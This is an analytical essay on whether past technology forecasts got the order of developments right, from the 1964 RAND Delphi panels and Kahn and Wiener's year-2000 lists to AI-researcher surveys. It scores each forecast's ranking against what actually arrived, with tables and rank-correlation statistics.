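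| Both events less than about 20 years ahead | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 17 of 20 |
| One nearer, one further off | 33 of 35 | 33 of 35 | 20 of 24 |
| Both about 20 years ahead or more | 8 of 15 | 6 of 18 | 2 of 5 |

When one event was near and the other distant, the panels ordered 86 of 94 pairs correctly. When both were distant, they ordered 16 of 38 correctly, slightly fewer than the 19 expected by chance. The 38 pairs come from only 18 events, which is too little evidence to conclude that the panels did worse than chance or to rule out modest skill. Still, their 42 per cent accuracy was below the figure of about 60 per cent that the worked example in the previous section suggested for pairs of distant events.

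Some of the high score for the mixed pairs came from easy comparisons. It took little expertise in 1964 to see that computers would help to control air traffic before they produced a universal language. The panels did show some skill at ordering developments within the next two decades, but on the science list they ordered only six pairs in ten correctly.

At the distant end of the list, the panel predicted fusion power in 1986, control of the weather in 1990, general immunisation in 1994 and the correction of genes in 2000. Only the correction of genes has happened, so a science ministry that prepared for these technologies in the panel's order would have started with the three that have not.

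### Dates against order

The 1964 study is usually judged by its predicted dates. Ten events allow a fair test of those dates, because the quartile range for each in Gordon and Helmer's text has passed and the outcome is reasonably clear.

| Event | Median | Quartile range | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed craft able to inspect and destroy satellites | 1967 | 1967–1970 | 1968 |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969 |
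| Ultra-light synthetic materials | 1971 | 1970–1978 | 1971 |
| Air traffic control tracking all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | 1975 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | not yet |
| Control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | not yet |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | 2023 |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | not yet |
| General immunisation | 1994 | 1983–2000 | not yet |
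| Correction of hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 2000 |

Five of the ten events arrived inside their quartile ranges, which is the share expected from good calibration, but the hits were mostly early events. All four events with medians before 1975 fell inside their ranges, compared with only one of the six later ones. Several other ranges, including the one for commercial ballistic transport, ended in "never", so no delay could have proved them wrong.

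Over the same three lists, the panels put 132 of 172 scorable pairs in the right order, or 77 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. It is fairer to compare events by how far away they were. For events due within about a decade, the dates were already good and the order added little to them, since events bunched into the same few years are easy to swap. For events more than twenty years away, both the dates and the order among those events were poor. For pairs with one event from each group, the order was right nine times in ten, the only case in the study where the ranking clearly held up despite errors in the dates.

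The panels expected all five of the missed developments in the table too early, but they underestimated population growth. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few, and Gordon and Helmer noted that its curve ran well below an extrapolation of past growth. It forecast around 8 billion for 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion by 2020, as Bauman (2020) pointed out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short look back on RAND's website. No single shift in dates would therefore correct the whole study.

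### Whether another panel would have given the same order

A ranking is more useful if a second group of experts would have produced much the same one. Two panels in the study dated some of the same ideas, which allows a small test of this.

The science and automation panels were both asked, in identical wording, about man-machine symbiosis, Gordon and Helmer's term for a direct link between brain and computer that would extend a person's intelligence. It came 23rd on both lists. The science panel's median was 2020 and the automation panel's was 2010, which is remarkably close given that the quartile ranges ran from 1990 to "never" and from 1985 to 2600. Automatic translation came fourth on the science list and tenth on the automation list, though the dates were close. The science panel's median lies between 1971 and 1975, and that of the automation panel, which was asked about translation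 with correct grammar, lies between 1974 and 1979.

The two panels' agreement is not fully independent, because Gordon and Helmer sent every respondent the questionnaires of all six panels, and some people answered for panels other than their own. The panels could also agree on a wrong date, as they did for automated translation. Both expected it about two decades before the web made it common, and the grammatical version that the automation panel forecast came about four decades late.

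The science and space lists share four more items: weather control, contact with extraterrestrials, gravity control and a long-lasting coma that would let people travel into the future. Both panels put weather control first. The science panel then expected contact, gravity control and the coma, in that order, while the space panel put the coma ahead of the other two, so the panels disagreed on the order of two of the six pairs. None of the four has happened, so nobody can say which panel was closer, but the disagreement is another sign that the order at the far end of the lists carries little information.

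Changes of wording also affected the order, and the IQ machine is the best-documented case. The item was first worded "Computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the answers were so scattered that the upper quartile was "never". For the third round, Gordon and Helmer substituted a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. For the fourth round, they added a note that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

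Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how sharper wording can produce agreement. The sharper wording did produce agreement, but the first change also replaced one event with a much easier one. The panel never agreed on when machines would be the most significant intelligence on Earth, because Gordon and Helmer stopped asking. The five-year shift between the last two rounds hardly matters for the ranking. If the IQ machine had kept its later date and dropped below the home newspapers to 22nd place, two discordant pairs would have become concordant and two concordant pairs discordant, leaving tau at 0.46.

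Besides seeing the reworded question, the automation panel had read a minority's argument between those rounds that the machine would come within twenty years, because researchers would by then have solved general problems of pattern recognition. The median moved towards the minority's view and became less accurate. In the space panel, by contrast, a minority argued that nobody would make propellant on the Moon for fifty years or more, if ever, because carrying the machinery there would cost too much. That was a good reason, and it has held up so far, but the final median was 1990. Gordon and Helmer conceded afterwards that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and given the panels more chance to criticise them.

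### What other checks found

Gordon repeated the exercise in 1969 with Robert Ament, in a report on technological and scientific developments catalogued by the Institute for the Future (IFTF). In 1970, Ament compared the two studies. He could test whether the new panel agreed with the old one, but he could hardly test either against events, because only the first two of the 31 science breakthroughs and at most one of the 25 automation items had median dates of 1970 or earlier.

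Later reviewers have mostly counted hits and misses. Edward Cornish, the editor of *The Futurist* magazine, checked a set of old forecasts in 1997 and found about two-thirds correct. Bauman credited the 1964 panels with correctly forecasting artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automated translators. He was generous about some stranger items, noting that several militaries were training marine mammals when one expert foresaw animals bred for "low-grade labor". Counts like these don't measure the order of events or how late they came, so a forecast of translators for the early 1970s counts as correct although the translators came a generation late.

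One such list can be used to test the ranking, however. More than forty years after the study, Gordon gave it what he called a cursory review in a chapter on the Delphi method for the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation. He named 13 forecasts that had been on target and five big misses. All 13 successes and three of the misses (fusion power, general immunisation and limited weather control) are on the science panel's list. The other two misses were the population forecast and a crewed landing on Mars.

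If Gordon's successes count as having happened and his three misses as not having happened, they form 39 pairs of a success and a miss. The panel ranked the success first in 33 of them, which gives a tau of 0.69. That is higher than the 0.57 above, partly because Gordon's list includes the pill and desalination, which gave the panel six easy pairs. Gordon was also judging forecasts from his own study. Still, he chose the events and judged the outcomes with no ranking in mind, and his verdicts show the same pattern. The panel ranked ten successes ahead of the first miss, fusion power. After that, successes and misses alternate: self-replicating molecules (success), weather control (miss), synthetic protein (success), general immunisation (miss) and the correction of hereditary defects (success).

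## The Hudson Institute's three lists for the year 2000

The RAND panels of 1964 did best at separating near developments from distant ones. Three years later, Kahn and Wiener of the Hudson Institute made a similarly broad division in *The Year 2000*, sorting 135 possible innovations into three lists by likelihood. They did not date individual items, so the lists can be scored only as a coarse ranking.

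### Three grades of likelihood

The book began in October 1965, when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a group of thirty people to study the year 2000. The Academy asked Kahn, a member of the group, to compile likely developments as a starting point for the others, according to material collected in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). Kahn's biographer later called the book the most important work in its field.

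The first list has 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by 2000, from lasers with many uses to artificial moons that would light large areas at night. The second has 25 that they considered less likely but important, including "true" artificial intelligence, room-temperature superconductors and suspended animation lasting years or centuries. They would have accepted even-money bets on these, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between five to one against and five to one in favour. The third list has ten far-out possibilities, such as interstellar travel and antigravity. Kahn and Wiener did not believe that any would happen by 2000, "or perhaps ever".

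Read as a ranking, the lists place every event on the first list ahead of every event on the second, and every event on the second ahead of every event on the third. Events on the same list are tied. The 135 events make 9,045 pairs, and the lists order only 3,750 of them. For example, Kahn and Wiener put human hibernation for hours or days and human hibernation for months or years together on the first list, though the longer kind could hardly come first.

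The numbers on the first list are not a ranking either. Kahn and Wiener explained them when they printed the list in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the Academy's journal. The first 25 items were ones most people would welcome as progress. The next 25 were controversial because they might, for example, threaten privacy or spread nuclear weapons. The last 50 were included because they were interesting and to show that anyone could fairly easily produce a hundred "almost certain" innovations. Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* (2014), a blog post by an economist, praises Kahn for making lasers his number one prediction, but lasers were only the first item in the group that most people would welcome.

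RAND had 82 respondents. For their list of 100, Kahn and Wiener thanked four people for suggestions.

### How many of the hundred arrived

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) is the best-known check of the first list. Richard Albright asked eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to rate each of the 100 forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable forecast that had come true, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had come true. A 3 meant that it had not happened yet but might, a 4 that it was wrong, and a 5 ("What?") that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

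The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers. The four worst-rated were the two kinds of hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and a cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

A forecast can fail under this pass mark even when most judges think it came true. If six judges rate it "Okay" and two say "not yet", the average is 2.25 and it fails. The rule therefore counts against forecasts on which the judges disagreed. Muehlhauser reports that they disagreed a great deal, mostly about vaguely worded items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

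Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, was surprised by Albright's low figure but got nearly the same number when he scored the list himself, using what he called tough grading. The economist Paul Krugman gave a lower figure in a magazine column, *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (1998). Richardson, who scored all three lists in 2008, was stricter still, and Rantanen (2007), a Finnish technology journalist, was the strictest of all.

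| Scorer | First-list innovations judged to have arrived by 2000 |
|---|---|
| Hines | 49, and another 25 close |
| Albright's panel | about 45 |
| Krugman (writing in 1998) | about 33 |
| Richardson | 27, and another 21 in part |
| Rantanen | about 20 |

The highest count is more than twice the lowest, and much of the gap comes from how the forecasts were worded. Albright's judges put lasers among the four best forecasts, but Rantanen did not count them as a success because people use lasers less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted. The scorers also disagreed about home computers. Krugman credited Kahn with foreseeing that most people would have a computer at home, while Rantanen wrote that the list contained no prediction of the personal computer. The British economist John Kay thought the Hudson forecasters had expected homes to have terminals connected to a central machine. The list supports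 all three readings, since it includes both a shared computer that households pay for by use and a home computer that runs the household.

Scorers agree much more about which fields did well. Albright divided the 100 forecasts into nine fields, which *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a summary published by Bell Labs, lists in full. They include materials, defence, aerospace, health and the environment. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or less in every other field. Krugman found that the correct forecasts were mainly in information processing. Kay found very few outside electronics. There were no personal flying platforms, programmed dreams or undersea colonies, and cars still ran on petrol.

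Kahn and Wiener gave the computing items the same grade as the undersea colonies, so their list does not rank computing against the other items. On a plain reading, 15 to 20 of the 100 items belong to computers and communication. If 80 per cent of those arrived by 2000 and 45 items arrived in total, then between 36 and 39 per cent of the rest arrived. Now consider all pairs of one computing item and one other item in which exactly one had arrived by 2000. A forecaster who had simply put computing ahead of everything else would have ordered about 87 per cent of those pairs correctly.

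Albright thought this could have been foreseen. In 1967, computers and communication equipment were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper, and he argues that falling costs lead to further falls because cheaper tools let more people experiment and contribute. He advises looking for sustained trends of that kind.

That advice is sound but limited, because in 1967 it would also have favoured aviation. Kay points out that travellers normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939 and in six hours by jet in 1969, and that thirty years later the service was essentially the same. A forecaster who extended the trend in speed would have expected the giant supersonic jets on Kahn and Wiener's list. A visible trend also does not persuade everyone. Krugman counted the correct forecasts and found that they were in information processing, yet in the same column he predicted that the internet's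 growth would slow drastically and that by 2005 its effect on the economy would look no greater than the fax machine's.

### Whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident

Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each item on the first list, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and usually long before. They added that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". About 45 of the 100 items came true, so if they meant that they expected 90 to 95 to do so, they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people answering general knowledge questions, who are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure.

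Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, on which they agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had a "great likelihood", meaning perhaps 65 to 90 per cent each. That still implies roughly 60 to 85 of them arriving. He prefers the harsher reading because of the second list, which covered bets from five to one against to five to one in favour, or probabilities of 17 to 83 per cent. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the first 100 items must have had a probability above 83 per cent.

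The last step is the weak one, because Kahn and Wiener called the second list "substantially less likely" as a group, and somebody who sorts 125 items into two lists may well let their probabilities overlap. But the *Daedalus* version still favours Muehlhauser's conclusion. It introduces the first list as areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur", which is hard to reconcile with a probability of 65 per cent.

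Kahn and Wiener seem to have made predictions in their lists, since they quoted betting odds. The book's introduction denies that the book is an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, and the preface to Daedalus describes the aim as suggesting alternative futures from which people could choose. Muehlhauser argues that the denial covers the book's broad scenarios and not the lists, which contain concrete statements with a deadline and a stated degree of confidence. Kahn and Wiener were careful about the scenarios, which make up much of the book. They called their main one "surprise-free" and said that it might be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have less than one chance in a hundred of happening.

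Kahn and Wiener were also too optimistic about the second list. At even odds, 12 or 13 of its 25 items should have arrived by 2000, but Krugman found that none had. Even if every item had been at the bottom of the range, with one chance in six, about four should have arrived, and the probability of none would be about 1 per cent, assuming that the items were independent. Excessive optimism about both lists, like the common delay in the model used to score the RAND panels, makes the probabilities wrong but can leave the order of the grades intact.

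### Testing the order of the grades

Richardson scored all 135 items, so his results can test that order. He counted 27 hits and 22 partial hits. All the hits and all but one of the partial hits were on the first list.

If the 27 hits were spread at random among the 135 forecasts, the two lower lists, with 35 forecasts between them, would contain seven hits on average. The probability that they would contain none is 108/135 × 107/134 × … × 74/101, or about one in 10,000. Another count gives 26 hits, which makes the probability about one in 6,600. Counting partial hits as well brings the total to 49, and the probability that at most one of these would fall in the lower lists is less than one in a million.

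Krugman's rougher count gives a similar result. He found about 33 hits on the first list and none on the second. If the hits were spread at random over the 125 items, the probability of that split would be about one in 6,000. Each count is one person's judgment, but Krugman and Richardson had no obvious reason to make the same mistake. Krugman was arguing that technology had disappointed everyone, so he had a motive to be strict with both lists.

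Each of Richardson's 27 hits forms a concordant pair, in the sense used for the RAND panels, with each of the 35 lower items. That makes 945 concordant pairs and no discordant ones, so tau is 1. The highest tau among the three RAND lists was 0.59.

A perfect score greatly exaggerates the skill involved, partly because the first list is worded much more broadly. Twenty-one of its 100 items begin with the word "new", including new techniques in adult education and new methods of teaching languages, and some of these were almost certain to appear within a third of a century. The second list includes items such as room-temperature superconductors, which did not exist in 2000 under even the most generous reading. The grades therefore partly reflect how easy each forecast was to satisfy.

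A rough correction is to remove from the list the items that came true only because of loose wording. If 14 of Richardson's 27 hits were of this kind, the probability that the other 13 would all be on the first list by chance is still only about 1 in 110. Vague wording therefore probably explains part of the result but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The card-dealing calculation also treats the 27 hits as independent, but many of them follow from one development, the falling cost of electronics, which produced the video recorder, the pocket telephone, the automated bank and several other items on the list. If the hits came in a handful of clusters, the true probability is much higher than one in 10,000, though nobody can say by how much without Richardson's scores for each item and a judgment about which items belong together.

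The most serious objection is that the lower lists were easy to recognise as unlikely. A reader of science magazines in 1967 would also have put interstellar travel behind better weather forecasts. As with the RAND lists, nobody polled outsiders at the time, so there is no proper baseline. The 1964 science panel had similarly separated likely from unlikely developments, putting the control of gravity at the bottom of its list. Kahn and Wiener also did this well, but their grades contain no finer judgement to test. The order of the second and third lists is untested too, because Richardson found no full hit on either.

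### Arrivals since 2000

Kahn and Wiener set their deadline at 2000, but the order of their lists can still be checked against later events. If items on the second list have arrived since 2000 while many on the first have not, the order is less accurate than it looked at the time.

Three of the 25 items on the second list have arguably arrived by December 2026. "True" artificial intelligence has the strongest case. Another is the major use of rockets for commercial or private transport, since private companies now launch satellites routinely and carry paying passengers into orbit. The weakest case is near-complete control of small changes in heredity. Doctors have been able to prescribe an approved gene-editing treatment since 2023, but it corrects only one kind of inherited disease, so counting this item is generous. Fusion power and room-temperature superconductors for practical use have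 not arrived, and neither has anything on the third list.

If only artificial intelligence counts, there are 73 discordant pairs and tau falls from 1 to 0.86. Artificial intelligence arrived after Richardson's 27 hits, as forecast, but before the 73 first-list items that he did not count as full hits, assuming none of these had arrived in the meantime. If all three count, there are 219 discordant pairs and tau is 0.63, close to the scores of the RAND panels.

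Some of the 73 were realised later. Krugman's example of a failure was automated housekeeping, because Kahn had regarded cleaning robots as more or less a sure thing by 2000, but the Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002. Amazon's shop without checkouts, which opened to the public in 2018, is close to the automated grocery store on the list. The American regulator approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, and few people would now deny that this is the "relatively effective appetite and weight control" of item 16. Each of these late arrivals turns some discordant pairs into concordant ones, so 0.63 is probably too low.

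The chance calculation changes more. Adding the three second-list events and the three late first-list ones to Richardson's hits gives 33 arrivals, 30 of them from the first list. If events had been assigned to the lists at random, three or fewer of the 33 would fall in the lower lists about once in 136 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the count that stops at 2000. The first list is still clearly ahead, but the evidence is much weaker than in Richardson's count. The result also depends on where one looks for late arrivals, because a full search of the 73 would surely find more than three.

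## Surveys that asked AI researchers to date capabilities, from 1972 to 2026

The general forecasters of the 1960s asked only a few questions about thinking machines. AI researchers have since predicted in far more detail when their field would achieve particular capabilities, and enough of those capabilities now exist to check the predicted order.

The first forecasts came from individuals. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to the original texts. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and write music that critics valued. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

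When a forecaster moves a date like this, the order of their predictions can change unless the other dates move too, and few individuals published enough dates to check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s. The experts contradicted one another, their dates looked no different from those of non-experts, and the most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Because Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single date for human-level AI, their collection can't be used to test whether forecasters put different capabilities in the right order. That requires forecasters who date several capabilities at the same time.

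### Michie's poll of 1972

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated the number of years until each of four developments: a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human, significant industrial spin-off, contributions from machine intelligence to the study of the brain, and contributions from the study of the brain to machine intelligence.

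According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent of respondents expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the same answers as a rough three-way split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, with almost nobody expecting it sooner than 20. The two accounts seem to differ over whether "20 years" means "by then" or "about then". Either way, the median respondent expected human-level machines between 1992 and 2022.

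That date was surprisingly accurate for 1972. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and by 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century. By a generous standard, the middle respondent was off by a few years. A strict judge would say that no machine has the full range of an adult's abilities even now, which would make the date too early by an unknown amount. Good's dates were much less accurate, although Good knew the subject as well as anyone in the poll.

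The poll provides almost no evidence of how well respondents could rank the order of events, though, because a machine with adult human intelligence would itself be an enormous industrial spin-off. No respondent could sensibly have dated it before the first spin-off. Industry did get its spin-off first. The computer maker Digital Equipment began using R1, the first commercially successful expert system, to configure customers' orders around 1980, and by 1986 the program was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Michie claimed little for the results, writing that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that for the time being one could only collect opinions.

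### Nine products that a panel dated in 1973

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) provides a much better test of order. The four researchers, two from Lockheed and two from the Stanford Research Institute, ran a three-round Delphi study with 41 AI experts. They presented it to engineers in *IEEE Spectrum* (1974).

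The survey began with a list of 21 imaginary products. At a workshop in San Francisco, participants acted as consultants to a company that had hired some of the best people in AI and had to choose what to sell first. They judged 13 of the products feasible and likely to be available within 15 years, by about 1989. One of the 13 was a machine that used an animal's brain and visual system.

The Delphi panel then estimated when prototypes would exist. The table lists the nine products that the article describes in detail. Its last column gives the first system that fits each description reasonably well, whether or not it succeeded commercially.

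| Product | Prototype expected | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | late 1970s | 1982: Japanese police adopt NEC's fingerprint system |
| Industrial robot that coordinates eye and hand | about 1980 | 1979: General Motors' Consight picks parts from a conveyor |
| Order taker that understands spoken requests | about 1980 | 1996: Charles Schwab's spoken stock-quote line |
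| Game player that can learn any game | by 1980 | 2017: AlphaZero, for chess, shogi and Go |
| Automatic medical diagnostician | about 1980 | 2018: US regulator authorises IDx-DR for eye disease |
| Robot tutor close to a human teacher | early 1980s | 2023: Khan Academy's Khanmigo |
| Automated intelligence system that gathers facts and draws inferences | early 1980s | 2025: OpenAI's deep research agent |
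| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | mid-1980s | 2016: Microsoft matches professional transcribers |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | mid-1980s | not yet |

The panel's dates were mostly far off. It expected all nine prototypes within about ten years of one another, but the first eight took 46 years to appear. Six of the nine came more than thirty years late or have not yet appeared. Only the fingerprint system and the factory robot arrived roughly when the panel expected.

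The forecast's order held up far better than its dates. It gave eight pairs the same date and ordered the other 28, of which 23 happened in the forecast order. Tau is 0.64, a little above the best of the three RAND panels, and a random order would do as well only about one time in 35. If long-range forecasts in general behaved like this one, it would make sense to use their order and ignore their dates.

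However, the list has only nine products, and the result depends heavily on one of them, the artificial organs. The article describes organs that can replace hearts, livers and lungs while keeping the whole body in balance, which nobody can make. But since 2013 surgeons have implanted an artificial heart from the French company Carmat that adjusts itself to the patient's activity. If that counts, tau falls to 0.36, and a random order would match it about one time in six. The typewriter's date matters less, because dating it from the dictation software released in 1997 doesn't change the order of any pair.

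Four of the five discordant pairs involve that typewriter. The panel put it near the end of the list, but it arrived before the game player, the diagnostician, the tutor and the intelligence system. In 1974 a machine could transcribe 50 to 100 words if the speaker said them one at a time. According to the article, a computer cannot divide continuous speech into words unless it knows the structure of the language and often the meaning too. On that view, a good typewriter would need much of the knowledge that a good tutor needs. But programs later learned transcription from large collections of recorded speech without understanding much, while tutoring became possible only with language models.

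IEEE Spectrum illustrated the knowledge problem with a car that runs over a toy in a driveway. In the sentences that follow, "it" refers to the accident, then the toy, then the driveway, and a listener needs to know about toys and paving to follow them. Nobody in 1974 could give a computer that knowledge in general form. The problem delayed both the tutor and the intelligence system, which is probably why they arrived so close together forty years later, and a shared delay like this makes forecast dates wrong without changing the order.

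The researchers had little faith in their own method. Answering all three rounds took an expert about five hours, and some who disliked the questionnaire filled it in half-heartedly. Specialists rated their own expertise modestly and novices did not, so most respondents ended up as "moderately expert" and the specialists' views lost their extra weight. The researchers also wrote that they knew of a tendency to overestimate the near future and underestimate the distant one, but the dates they collected were still thirty years too early.

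### Forty years with few surveys

Muehlhauser found no further expert survey about human-level AI until 2005, and thinks many researchers had learned from the failure of the early promises. John McCarthy, who named the field, told a reporter in 1978 that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". In NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980), a study group that included Marvin Minsky and was led by the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how much development it would take to automate various functions of a space mission.

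When surveys resumed, most asked about a single event. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* summarises a set from the early 2010s in which the typical AI researcher gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues returned to asking about a list of separate capabilities.

### Twelve tasks from the 2016 survey

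Grace and colleagues wrote to the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, the two leading conferences on machine learning. About a fifth replied, 352 people. Besides the main question, the survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each person saw only a few tasks, so the median date for a typical task comes from thirty or forty answers, two or three times as many as the RAND panels had.

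Twelve of the tasks have a fairly clear outcome. The table lists them by unrounded median, which separates the four that round to 2024.

| Task | Forecast median | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019: Pluribus |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | not yet |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | September 2022: Whisper |
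| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023: GPT-4 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021: Codex |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | not yet |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020: Agent57 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | November 2022: ChatGPT |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | not yet |
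| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | not yet |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2026 |

The 2016 ranking put 39 of the 60 scorable pairs in the right order, so its tau is 0.30. A random order would do as well about one time in nine. The ranking is worse than those from the 1964 panels and much worse than the one from 1973, although the 2016 researchers were forecasting over a shorter period and knew far more about the technology. The four medians that round to 2024 lie within eight months of each other and hardly amount to a forecast of the order, but leaving out the six pairs among them gives the same tau.

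The judgement about laundry is the most likely to need revision. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations for more than a decade, but none is known to have kept up with a shop employee on a normal mix of clothes. If one had done so this December, tau would be 0.33.

The order suffered because the researchers were too cautious about work that a computer does on a screen and too hopeful about work that needs hands. AI has mastered eight of the tasks, all before their median dates, the first six by one to five years and the two in mathematics by 25 and 33 years. Both tasks for robots are overdue. No single correction to the dates would fix both errors. In 1973 nearly all the large errors went in the same direction, and the order was still largely right.

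The forecast ordered tasks of the same kind more accurately than tasks of different kinds, but the difference came almost entirely from robotics. With the twelve tasks sorted into language and code, games, mathematics, and robotics, the forecast correctly ordered 11 of the 14 scorable pairs within a group (79 per cent) and 28 of the 46 pairs between groups (61 per cent). Without the two robot tasks, it got 23 of the remaining 30 between-group pairs right (77 per cent), about the same as the result within groups. It correctly ordered only 5 of the 16 pairs that combined a robot task with a task of another kind.

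Distance in time had a larger effect, and the pattern was the same as in the 1964 panels. The median forecasts for the first eight tasks were within ten years, and those for the last four were later.

| Pairs in the forecast order, 2016 survey | Right | Scorable |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks within ten years | 14 | 27 |
| One within ten years, one later | 24 | 28 |
| Both later | 1 | 5 |

The researchers ranked the near tasks no better than chance, partly because the median dates were so close together. Among the four distant tasks, they put only one pair in the right order. They expected a machine to write a bestseller and to learn Go from as few games as a person before it could win the Putnam mathematics competition or prove new theorems, but machines did the mathematics first. They correctly ordered six in seven of the pairs that matched a near task with a distant one, and all four mistakes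 in those pairs involved a robot.

### Mathematics before housework

Respondents to the 2016 survey expected machines to be able to fold laundry almost 38 years before they could prove theorems worth publishing in a leading journal. That survey came before anyone had seen what large language models could do, but the order stayed much the same when Grace and colleagues repeated it with 738 respondents in 2022 and with 2,778 in the autumn of 2023, nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house around 2040, prove publishable theorems around 2045, and solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2050.

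In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof came about 24 years ahead of the forecast. Electricians still wire houses by hand. Even if robots learn to do housework next year, machines will have done research mathematics first, the reverse of the forecast order.

Robots have done reasonably well for decades in places where the work is arranged for them, but survey respondents misjudged how they would do in untidy homes. Since 2024, car makers such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz have been trying out humanoid robots in their factories to carry and place parts. The 1973 panel had much the same sort of job in mind for its robot with eyes and hands, the only product on its list to arrive early.

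They had less excuse for this error than for most, because people in the field had been explaining the difficulty since the beginning. In the article that reported his poll, Michie wrote that robotics looks like the simplest kind of knowledge system but is really the most complex. People can see that chess grandmasters are good because chess also has amateurs, but everyone has practised finding a way through a room and fitting objects together all day since infancy, so everyone takes those skills for granted. He thought a walk to the tobacconist was a much harder mission for a computer than Apollo, because a computer could steer a spacecraft to the Moon and back with fairly simple equations, while on the walk the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

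Simon had argued something similar in 1960. In the passage containing his often-quoted forecast that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do, he also asked what people would still be paid for. Muehlhauser shows from the full text that Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that requires flexible handling in rough physical surroundings. That prediction has held up well. But Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in some kinds of open-ended problem solving, where AI has advanced much faster.

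In 1962 I. J. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that getting from there to a human baby would require spending many times as much, and getting to a baby Newton only a small percentage more. His forecast put hardly any weight on dates, and its order was appealing because it followed evolution. AI developed in a different order and could do mathematics before it could move around as well as a lizard.

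So the correct order was available, but the researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023 largely ignored it. Part of the reason may be that a survey describes each task in a sentence. "Fold laundry" sounds like a smaller job than "prove a theorem", and respondents with a minute for each task will tend to rank them by how hard they are for people, even when, like these researchers, they know very well how much their own programs struggle with things a child can do.

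Another reason would have been hard to foresee in 1960. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so a system can attempt millions of problems at the speed of the hardware and learn from each one. But a robot has to move real cloth, one shirt at a time, or rely on a simulation that gets cloth slightly wrong. I would guess that this difference explains more of the gap than the difficulty of mathematics itself.

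### Milestones whose order depends on the question

All these surveys also asked when AI in general would arrive, and the order of events in the answers depends heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The 2016 medians were 2061 for tasks and about 2138 for occupations. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. By 2023 the medians had moved to 2047 and 2116, still about seventy years apart.

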